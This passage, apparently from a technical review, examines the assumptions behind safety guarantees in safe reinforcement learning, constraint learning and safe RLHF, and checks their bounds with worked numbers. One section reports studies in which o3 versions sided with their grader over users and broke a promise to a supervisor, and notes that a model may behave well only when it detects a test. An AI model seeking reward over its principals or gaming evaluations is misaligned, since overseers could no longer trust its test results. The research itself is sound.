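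The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The person's labels must all be correct, and the agent must start with a policy that is safe in every state, such as standing still for a cleaning robot. A car travelling at speed a metre behind a lorry has no such option, so the person would have to think several seconds ahead and label the actions that lead there as unsafe.

The third assumption is that the true rule is on the initial list. Bennett and colleagues call this assumption a major limitation. If the rules use only distance but safety also depends on ice, a "safe" label at 8 metres on a dry road also marks 8 metres on a frozen road as safe. A longer list with more complicated rules could include the true rule, but more labels would then be needed before the rules agree on any case.

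A second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected total reward is within α of the best safe policy's. Ignoring some logarithms and measures of complexity, the number of human labels grows with T² · log(1/α), while the number of episodes the agent needs grows at least as fast as T⁴/α. Tightening α from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the labels by three and the episodes by at least 100.

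The bound on the number of episodes is far too large to be practical. For the type of environment in Bennett and colleagues' experiment, it is roughly T⁹S⁹A⁴/α², where T is the number of steps per episode, S the number of underlying states and A the number of actions. The experiment had T = 5, S = 21 and A = 4, so with α = 0.1 the bound is about 4 × 10²² episodes, even before including constant factors.

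In practice, SABRE needed 7,000 episodes. In five runs it took no unsafe actions, ended with near-optimal reward and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. It used a standard learning algorithm that has no guarantee of efficiency, so the second theorem doesn't explain the good result. The safety proof still applies because it doesn't depend on how quickly the agent learns.

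### Every mixture of safe demonstrations is safe

A demonstration can also serve as a safety label that marks a whole way of driving as acceptable. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses such demonstrations to infer constraints from drivers who have different goals but obey the same limits. The learner is given neither the goals nor the limits.

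Suppose that each demonstrator i follows a policy with visitation distribution dᵢ, and that safety means keeping an expected discounted cost J at or below a limit ξ. The cost is linear in visitation:

J(d) = Σ d(s, a) · c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Now take any policy whose visitation is a mixture, d = Σ λᵢdᵢ, where the weights λᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1. Then

J(d) = Σ λᵢ · J(dᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ · ξ = ξ

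so the mixture is safe too. The same argument works for any number of constraints at once, and nobody needs to know c or ξ. One way to produce a mixture is to pick a demonstrator at random before each drive and follow that person's policy throughout. Demonstrators don't have to be good at the task, only safe.

If the demonstrators aren't safe, the same calculation still shows that no mixture has a higher J than the worst of them. But J is an average, so a mixture of a flawless driver and one exactly at the limit satisfies the constraint even though some of its drives end badly.

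For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replace visitation with features, such as speed, distance to other cars and whether the car has left the road. They assume the costs are linear in these features. Their algorithm, CoCoRL, finds the smallest convex set that contains every demonstrator's discounted feature totals. It turns the flat sides of this set into constraints, then trains a policy that satisfies them for any new reward.

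They also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the set, there are costs and limits that make the policy unsafe even though every demonstration is optimal for some reward. This formalizes a complaint by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, that learned constraints tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Both groups address this with demonstrations of many different tasks, which enlarge the set of behaviours known to be safe.

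This caution limits the reward the learner can earn. If the new reward is linear in the same features, a mixture can't score higher than its best component, so the learner might as well pick the best demonstration. Staying within the set is more useful than copying when the environment changes, because the proof uses only the feature totals. A policy that stays within the set is still safe among different drivers, whereas a copied policy may produce different totals there.

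Lindner and colleagues tested this at a simulated junction. They learned constraints in traffic with defensive drivers, then switched to aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe after the switch, while the copied policies became unsafe. When CoCoRL's optimizer found no policy inside the set, it fell back on a controller that waited in front of the junction and scored zero. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations, all synthetic, to score well.

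With real recordings, the feature totals are estimates. The sample size in the paper's theorem is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), but it should be proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². For one demonstrator, one feature and γ = 0.99, the printed formula gives about 150 recordings as enough to keep the excess cost below 1 with 95% confidence. But if each drive costs either 0 or 100 with equal probability and the limit is 50, the average over 150 drives is more than 1 above the true mean about 40% of the time. The set would then include policies that exceed the limit by more than 1.

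Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a sufficient number:

recordings per demonstrator ≥ ln(nk/δ) / (2e²(1 − γ)²)

where n is the number of constraints, k the number of demonstrators and e the allowed excess cost. With three constraints, 200 demonstrators, δ = 0.05 and e = 1, each demonstrator would have to record about 47,000 drives. Allowing an excess of 10 cuts this to 470, but 10 is a tenth of the largest possible cost.

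### What the expert could have gained but didn't

While mixtures show which behaviours are safe, other methods infer which are unsafe from the rewards that an expert passed up. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assumed that the learner knows the expert's cost function and how the system moves. If the expert never takes a lower-cost route, something on that route is probably off limits. The method searches for such routes and learns part of the forbidden region, with a guarantee that this part is forbidden.

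*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) extends the idea to systems whose dynamics the learner has to estimate. The method makes small changes to the expert's actions, predicts the outcomes with a learned model instead of carrying the actions out, and keeps the variations that score higher than the expert. It then trains a neural network to label these variations unsafe.

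A lemma justifies the marking. Suppose the expert's drive earns the most reward any permitted drive can. If a different sequence of actions from the same point earns more, counting the best permitted continuation afterwards, it must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, a permitted drive would earn more than the expert's.

The lemma can prove that a behaviour is unsafe but never that one is safe. For example, it can't identify an open manhole in a side street that leads nowhere useful, because no better route passes over it. If the expert is imperfect, safe behaviour can also look unsafe, as when a driver doesn't take a shortcut because they don't know about it. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the lemma's assumptions to hold exactly, and use it to guide training.

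The experiments show an improvement on earlier work but nothing close to a guarantee. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trained on data from possibly unsafe policies. In the best case, a four-legged robot had 2.8 violating steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 under ICSDICE. A hopping robot had 17.6, compared with 110.6, which still amounts to a discounted failure count of about 1.8 at γ = 0.99 if the violations are evenly spread.

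A learned constraint may also cover more than the hazard itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies it with the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. A good driver avoids the wall and any position where it would be too late to brake. A constraint learned from that driver therefore depends on the car's stopping distance, and a heavier car with the same brakes could satisfy it and still hit the wall.

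## What does a guarantee built on preference ratings cover?

Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To train a policy on these comparisons, they first turn them into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 88% prefer B to C. The formula converts 73% into a score gap of 1 and 88% into a gap of 2. The gap between A and C is then 3, so the formula predicts that 95% of people would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. Developers train a reward model by adjusting a neural network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

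Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 103, 102 and 100, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best, but it matters when a guarantee compares a score with a fixed limit.

### One score to maximize and one to limit

In *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) train two models on crowdworkers' comparisons of pairs of answers. The reward model learns from judgments of which answer is more helpful, and the cost model learns from separate judgments of which is more harmful. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful.

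The crowdworkers also label each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which Dai and colleagues define as the cost of an imagined answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of counting as more harmful than the boundary answer, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance. Training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

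Ideally, the policy would maximize reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. Training maximizes reward − λ · cost. The weight λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

After three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. This is a good result but not a guarantee, since training could end with the average cost above the limit.

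### A safety test on unseen prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, lets the user choose a cost limit τ and an error probability δ:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the model to maximize reward while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below τ. The margin is there because repeated training on the same prompts makes the model look safer on them than it is.
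3. The trained model answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. From these scores, HC-RLHF computes an upper confidence bound U, which is the average test cost plus an allowance for luck.
4. If U is at most τ, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The proof is short. Let μ be the trained model's true average cost over all the prompts it might receive. The test prompts had no influence on training, so their costs are independent samples with mean μ, and U falls below μ with probability at most δ. HC-RLHF can return a model that breaks the limit only if μ > τ and U ≤ τ, which requires U < μ. Therefore

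P(HC-RLHF returns a model with μ > τ) ≤ δ

The proof does not depend on the pessimistic training in step 2. A worse training method would fail the test more often, but the guarantee would still hold.

With δ = 0.1, a returned model can still have less than a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training always produced models slightly above the limit, the test might still pass one in ten, and every returned model would break the limit. The risk also grows if a developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Over 20 attempts, each with new test prompts, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit could reach 88%.

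The printed algorithm compares U with zero instead of τ, which is correct only when τ is zero. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but if a developer then goes back to the original model, that model has not passed the test.

### No unsafe models in 30 trials

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. All 30 models passed the test, and all met the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05), which is barely below the 10% the theorem allows. The trials weren't fully independent, though, because they resampled their data from one pool. Since no model failed the test, the experiment also doesn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

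A second experiment tested five cost limits from 0 down to −12, with one training run per method at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Models based on LLaMA3.2-3B then answered 100 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared their answers. It rated HC-RLHF's answer as less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This lead is borderline statistically significant.

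### How large is the allowance for luck?

HC-RLHF normally computes U with Student's t-test, which assumes that the average test cost follows a bell curve. With 4,000 test prompts this is usually a good approximation, but it can fail when harms are rare and severe. Suppose ordinary answers have a cost of −0.1 and one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 2,000. The average cost is about +0.1, which exceeds a limit of zero. But a test with 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no severe answer. Every test cost is then −0.1, so the measured spread is zero and the model passes. The real error probability is therefore 67% instead of 10%.

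Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need a bell curve but does need costs to lie in a known range. For n test prompts and costs between 0 and 1, the allowance is

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) = √(2.303 / 8,000) ≈ 0.017

for δ = 0.1 and n = 4,000. A model with an average test cost of 0.03 would therefore get an upper bound of 0.047. The allowance grows in proportion to the range, so costs between −20 and 20 would make it 0.68. For costs between 0 and 1, reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.15 million prompts.

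Hoeffding's inequality can give a much looser bound than necessary. If every answer has a cost of either 0 or 1 and all 4,000 test answers have a cost of 0, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.058% on the average cost, about 30 times lower than the 1.7% from Hoeffding's inequality.

### An average score from a learned model

HC-RLHF guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it won't return a model whose average learned cost exceeds τ on new prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. The guarantee covers the policy on its own and takes the cost model's scores as given. It therefore makes no assumption about human error, and any mistakes people made when training the cost model remain in the scores.

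One problem is that comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that fix the zero in Safe RLHF. Subtracting 5 from every cost would fit the comparisons just as well, but a policy with an average cost of 4 would then average −1 and could meet a limit of zero. The limit corresponds to a level of safety only if the developer also uses some absolute judgements.

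The cost model can also misjudge individual answers. If harm and cost both lie between 0 and 1, then

average harm ≤ average learned cost + average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm

where all three averages are over the trained policy's own answers. HC-RLHF bounds only the first term on the right. In Safe RLHF, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and ranked 70% of pairs correctly. These figures come from the preference data, so the error on a new policy's answers may be different.

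*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) measured some of this error. Its cost model was trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, not on comparisons between answers. The model passed 898 of 1,000 answers from the trained policy, but human experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. Testing on more prompts would make the estimate of average cost more precise, but it would not reveal any of these 56 errors.

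The older Safe RLHF cost model made the opposite mistake, passing only 230 of the same 1,000 answers. Pandit and colleagues found that it reacted to words like "dangerous" even in refusals. They argue that this is partly because comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. In their example, five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, which pushes a safe answer's cost up to +0.1, on the unsafe side. But the training formula printed in *Safe RLHF* includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so adding comparisons also adds labels. With that formula, if the less harmful of two safe answers has a cost of −0.9, the best-fitting cost for the other is −0.45, still on the safe side. The errors on real answers therefore need another explanation.

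The developer could avoid the cost model's errors by having people label the test answers directly. Hoeffding's inequality would then bound the share of answers that people judge harmful, and 4,000 labels would give the same allowance of 0.017. The result would still depend on who labelled the answers. Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 66.5% of safety judgements.

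### Rare, severe harms

A model can have a low average cost and still give many unsafe answers or a few terrible ones. For example, 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 99 average zero. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started from a model whose average cost was about zero. That model would roughly meet an average-cost limit of zero, but their cost model scored 45% of the starting model's answers as unsafe.

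RAD compares the new model with the original across the whole range of costs. It ranks each model's answers by cost and compares answers at the same rank, so the new model's worst 1% are compared with the original's worst 1%. The developer can give more weight to the worst answers. In a version that counted only the worst answers, the cost model rated 97% of answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged that version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

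RAD's constraint doesn't guarantee a limit on the worst harms either, because it adds up the improvements across ranks and ignores any ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose a new model lowers the cost by 20 for 95% of ranks and raises it by 1,000 for the worst 5%. Its counted improvement is 0.95 × 20 = 19, which satisfies the experiment's requirement of at least 10. The paper's guarantee of lower risk applies only if no ranks get worse, a condition the researchers say is typically almost met by the end of training.

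### Different prompts

HC-RLHF's proof requires prompts in deployment to follow the same distribution as those in the test, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that they may not. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and attackers' prompts replace 5% of the normal ones, the average cost can rise by 0.05, about three times the Hoeffding allowance. Someone who controls all the prompts can keep sending a prompt that produces a high-cost response, even if similar prompts almost never appeared in the test.

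Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF and their own method on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Their own cost model rated 98 of Safe RLHF's answers unsafe, compared with 14 of their method's. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45% came from different prompts and human raters, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a safety rate can depend on the prompts.

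### What does "certifiable" mean?

The guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is of another kind. Instead of adjusting λ during training, Pandit and colleagues keep it fixed and maximize

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

where d is the cost limit. There is no penalty below the limit. Their theorem states that if no reward is larger than Rmax in size and λ ≥ Rmax/ε, the policy that maximizes this expression has an average learned cost of at most d + ε.

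In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε has a total below Rmax − λε, which is at most zero. The proof also assumes that a policy within the limit has a total of at least zero, but this is only certain if rewards can't be negative. With Rmax = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, a safe policy with a reward of −1 has a total of −1, while an unsafe policy with a reward of 1 that exceeds the limit by 0.15 has a total of −0.5. The unsafe policy has the higher total, even though it exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the requirement to λ ≥ 2Rmax/ε fixes the theorem.

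Even after the repair, the theorem describes the exact maximum of a formula, which neural network training may not reach. It gives no confidence level and doesn't require the finished model to pass a test on unseen prompts. Pandit and colleagues choose λ by experiment without using Rmax, so they don't check the theorem's condition. In one experiment they set λ to 30, which moved all the answers into the safe region but made many of them less helpful. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, the repaired theorem would give ε = 0.67 for that λ. Their costs run from 0 to 1, with a limit of 0.5 in that experiment, so the bound would be 1.17, which is higher than any possible cost.

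They also prove a result about individual answers, using best-of-n sampling with the penalty applied to each candidate separately. If at least one candidate meets the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. This is stronger than a bound on an average, but it still applies to learned cost and needs the same correction for negative rewards. Discarding every candidate above the limit is a simpler way to get the same protection. With ten candidates, more than 90% of answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also balances reward and cost while the model is answering, without changing its weights.

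### When do accurate ratings produce a good policy?

A reward model whose errors are tiny on average can still lead to a bad policy. The usual measure of the damage is regret, the difference in true average reward between the best available policy and the trained one.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best answer earns 0.99. The reward model is right about everything except one kind of answer, which it scores at 1 when the true reward is 0. That kind makes up one in 10,000 answers in the training data, so the average error is 0.0001. A policy that fully maximizes the learned reward gives that kind of answer every time, so its regret is 0.99.

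A short calculation shows when this can't happen. Let e be the reward model's average error on the training data. If training caps every answer's probability at k times its probability in the data, as a quantilizer does, the average error on the policy's answers is at most ke. Now compare the trained policy with the best policy under the same cap. The learned reward can underrate the best policy by at most ke and overrate the trained one by at most ke. If the trained policy has the higher learned reward, then

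regret ≤ 2ke

With k = 100, the reward model in the example guarantees a regret of at most 0.02. Without a cap, k can be as large as 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest answer in the data. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 requires an average error below 0.000000005. The error on the training data must therefore be very low compared with how far optimisation can move the policy. A KL penalty alone doesn't cap k.

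Pandit and colleagues give a regret bound for a system that samples several answers and favours those with high totals. The bound also multiplies model error by a measure of how far the best policy is from the original one. The printed version omits a factor of 1 + λ, which is needed because the penalty multiplies errors in the cost model by λ. A larger λ enforces the limit more strictly but also increases the effect of those errors.

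Another term in their bound remains even if both models are perfect. It makes the bound vacuous whenever the original model gives the top-scoring answer less often than about one time in eight. A language model rarely produces any particular long answer that often.

### Models that side with the grader

A test can also mislead if the policy behaves differently when it is being graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

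For a systematic test, the researchers trained two copies of each version on fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded one coding style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the two. The documents included the users' preference because a model trained only on the grader's might have adopted it by assuming that users shared it. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users. They also sided more with the grader over OpenAI's leadership, although the trend was weak or mixed on some tests.

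The researchers then used documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then turned out to need that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
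| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method has some limits. It usually identified the right party when the researchers tested it on other models they had trained to please a known party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The o3 versions had also learned from graders for tasks such as coding. Nobody has run the same experiment on a model trained with HC-RLHF.

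*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) warns that a reward-seeking model may score well on safety evaluations and still behave badly where nobody is grading it. HC-RLHF's proof rules this out by assuming that the model answers test prompts and users' prompts in the same way. For example, a model might break promises 9% of the time when it recognizes a test and 87% of the time otherwise. If it recognized all 4,000 test prompts, the Hoeffding version of HC-RLHF would typically certify that it breaks promises at most about 11% of the time.

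## What do wrong, late or inconsistent corrections do to the bounds?

The takeover bounds measure a person's mistakes with two numbers, the human error rate ε and the missed-takeover rate κ. Neither rate distinguishes accidental slips from mistakes made because the person doesn't know about a danger. This matters because the learner also trains on the corrections. Slips average out over many corrections, but the learner can't distinguish a mistake that a person makes every time from a preference.

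### Labels flipped at random

Suppose people label an action +1 for safe or −1 for unsafe, and the average of the labels they intend to give is m. Random slips reverse each label with probability ρ, whatever the action. The average of the recorded labels is then

(1 − ρ) · m + ρ · (−m) = (1 − 2ρ) · m

To recover m, the learner divides by 1 − 2ρ, which also magnifies the sampling error. That error shrinks as 1/√n for n labels, so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels.

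| Flip rate ρ | Remaining signal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 times as many |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times as many |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 times as many |

These factors compare worst-case guarantees, such as those from Hoeffding's inequality. The true ratio is higher when people nearly always intend the same label, because clean labels then vary very little. For example, when 90% of the intended labels are "unsafe", flips at ρ = 0.3 multiply the number of labels needed by about 16.

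The learner also has to know ρ. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful and ρ is 0.3. Labellers will mark 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 99% = 30.4% of the answers as harmful. Someone who believes that ρ is 0.304 will wrongly conclude that no answers are harmful, and a million more labels will only make them more confident in that conclusion.

One way to estimate ρ is to measure how often two labellers agree. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ². The 66.5% agreement among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers would correspond to a ρ of about 0.21, which triples the data needed. But this estimate misses shared mistakes, because labellers who all overlook the same harm still agree. The pooled labels also carry no signal in situations where two supervisors want opposite things and each supplies half the labels, unless the log records who gave each label.

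### A theorem for noisy preferences

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO's loss for a pair, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy's implied Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice. Let L′ be the loss for the opposite choice. Robust DPO minimizes

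[(1 − ρ) · L − ρ · L′] / (1 − 2ρ)

For example, if the model gives the truly better answer an 80% chance of winning, the loss on a clean label is 0.22. With ρ = 0.3, the corrected loss is −0.82 when the recorded label is correct and 2.65 when it is flipped. The average, 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65, is again 0.22. The correction preserves the average loss but makes individual values vary much more, so it needs extra data.

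The theorem bounds how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's under DPO's KL penalty. With high probability and ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ρ)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. The result covers the unaided policy and bounds lost reward, which may or may not include harm. It assumes that the learner knows ρ, that flips don't depend on the prompt or the answers, and that the policy's scores are linear in fixed features which the starting model's answers cover well. For neural networks, the error bound keeps an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

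The constants are also large. If the policy's scores, scaled by the KL weight, can range from -1 to 1, one factor in the required amount of data is about 3,200, compared with 6.25 for a 30% flip rate.

In practice, the correction worked with far less data. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped on average. On this noisy data, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. They generated the flips themselves and removed close calls beforehand, so the test matched the theory better than most human data would. On real conversations, where they assumed a flip rate of 0.1, robust DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate over its starting version by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

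Flips that depend on the content are much more harmful than random ones. Someone who reverses a share ρ of the labels and can choose which ones can move the average by up to 2ρ, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't undo the shift. Suppose 55% of honest labels call an action unsafe. Reversing a tenth of all labels, all of them "unsafe", leaves 45%, so the majority calls the action safe. Random flips at the same rate would leave 54%.

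### Hazards that a person never recognises

A blind spot has the same effect without any malice. Suppose the car passes cyclists too closely on a share h of its steps, and the supervisor, who doesn't know how much room a cyclist needs, never takes over for it. If C marks actual harm, κ includes all of these steps. Therefore κ ≥ h, and

discounted failure count ≥ h / (1 − γ)

With h = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the count is at least 0.1. Ten times as many hours of supervision would include ten times as many close passes and still no corrections. Training could raise h, because PVP treats the absence of a takeover as approval. If the same person reviewed the recordings to estimate κ, they would miss the close passes again.

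Extra supervisors help only with the mistakes they don't share. If three people each missed 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors would get past all three. But if half of each person's misses came from a blind spot that all three share, 10.1% would get past them, and adding more people with the same blind spot would never bring that below 10%.

### Behaviour doesn't separate aims from mistakes

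Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't identify and correct for a person's mistakes from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. For example, three different explanations fit a driver who passes cyclists with half a metre to spare. The driver may want to leave more room but misjudge the distance, or may want to leave exactly half a metre and do so perfectly. The driver may even want the opposite of what the first explanation supposes, but plan in a way that always backfires.

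More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows the policy perfectly. Whatever the learner does, it loses at least half the maximum possible amount under some reward that fits the behaviour. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns −1, but the learner can't tell which is which. If it picks one, it could lose 2 compared with the better action, while tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever action is better.

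Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and argue that this preference doesn't help here. The explanation "the driver wants to do whatever the driver does" takes barely more code than the driving itself. The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs than the original, so simplicity can't rule it out.

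The argument is weaker for explanations like "the driver wants to do whatever the driver does". Simplicity favours them only if the sensible explanation isn't itself the shortest description of the driving. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it isn't, partly because it is complicated. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one, and if brains do combine wants with flawed planning, a program that does the same might be the shortest description of behaviour. A similar argument would also suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, yet physicists do separate them. Even so, a short program that reproduced a brain wouldn't come with labels showing which parts are aims and which are errors.

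Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation. The takeover bounds depend on such assumptions because the human error rate ε counts mistakes, and nobody can measure it from a driving log without first deciding what a mistake is. Counting collisions as mistakes is uncontroversial and makes ε measurable for collisions, but it doesn't settle how closely a driver should follow the car in front.

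### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Most learners assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better actions with higher probability. People depart from this model systematically. For instance, most models assume that people discount the future exponentially, while behavioural research suggests that they discount it hyperbolically, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derive exact conditions on how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner infers the wrong reward.

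Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can make the learned reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, a person could exist whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward's parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. This hypothetical person differs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions demonstrated, which is an unlikely kind of bias.

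Their second theorem rules out such spikes by requiring the probability of an action to vary smoothly with the reward, in a sense measured by a constant c. Then

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) · (KL divergence of the person from the model)

If the driver brakes for a pedestrian with probability 0.99 and the model predicts 0.90, the KL divergence is 0.071. If every state were like this and c were 1, the squared error would be at most 0.14, so the typical error would be at most 0.38. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself takes a model with a quarter of the divergence. The theorem leaves out sampling error by assuming that the true reward fits the recorded data best under the true model. It also bounds only the error in the reward's parameters, and Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments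 a small error in the reward can cause a large loss of performance.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases acting in small test environments. Ignoring a known bias and assuming that the people were noisily rational hurt the learner's performance far more than differences between the biases did. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

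A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't judge a cheaper product on its merits. A robot wrongly infers from the shopper's choice that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst option available and moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Late takeovers can cause this kind of error. If a driver takes over when only an emergency stop can prevent a crash, a learner that assumes gentle braking was still possible will infer that the driver likes emergency stops.

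### Corrections that come late

A supervisor who responds slowly to every danger still lets errors through. Suppose the car begins a dangerous manoeuvre once every 500 steps and the person takes five steps, or half a second, to react. The car then takes about five bad actions per manoeuvre, so κ is 0.01. At γ = 0.99, this adds 1 to the discounted failure count.

The inequality that bounds unaided failures by supervised failures plus takeovers holds however late the takeovers are. If a takeover comes after the crash, the drive counts as a supervised failure.

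Late takeovers can do more damage to learning. If the car drifts towards a cone and steers away just as the person presses the paddle, HACO's penalty falls on the action that would have saved the car. That penalty is close to zero if the person also steers away, but a fixed penalty of 1 would punish the correct swerve as much as driving straight at the cone.

Li and colleagues blame such mistimed penalties for the result of their single fixed-penalty run, in which the car stayed parked and had 0% success, compared with 83% under the angle-based penalty. That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate timing, because the fixed penalty is also larger than the angle-based one whenever the two actions are less than 90 degrees apart. The larger penalty gives the car a stronger incentive to stay parked even if every takeover is on time.

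Pronovost and colleagues' lander experiment gives cleaner evidence because it varied the delay while keeping the penalty fixed. Late stops ruined RLIF but not RIFT, so the harm from a delay depends heavily on the learning method.

HACO's angle-based penalty ignores how strong an action is. For example, if the person brakes with full force on a straight road, a policy that brakes with a tenth of that force gets no penalty.

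### The same task with different controls

The input device also affects the corrections. Peng and colleagues trained cars with HACO and PVP for 40,000 steps each, using a steering wheel, a gamepad and a keyboard.

| Device and method | Person drove | Crashes in training | Test success | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, HACO | 53% | 42 | 36% | 1.45 |
| Wheel, PVP | 26% | 12 | 81% | 1.54 |
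| Gamepad, HACO | 71% | 55 | 0% | 1.97 |
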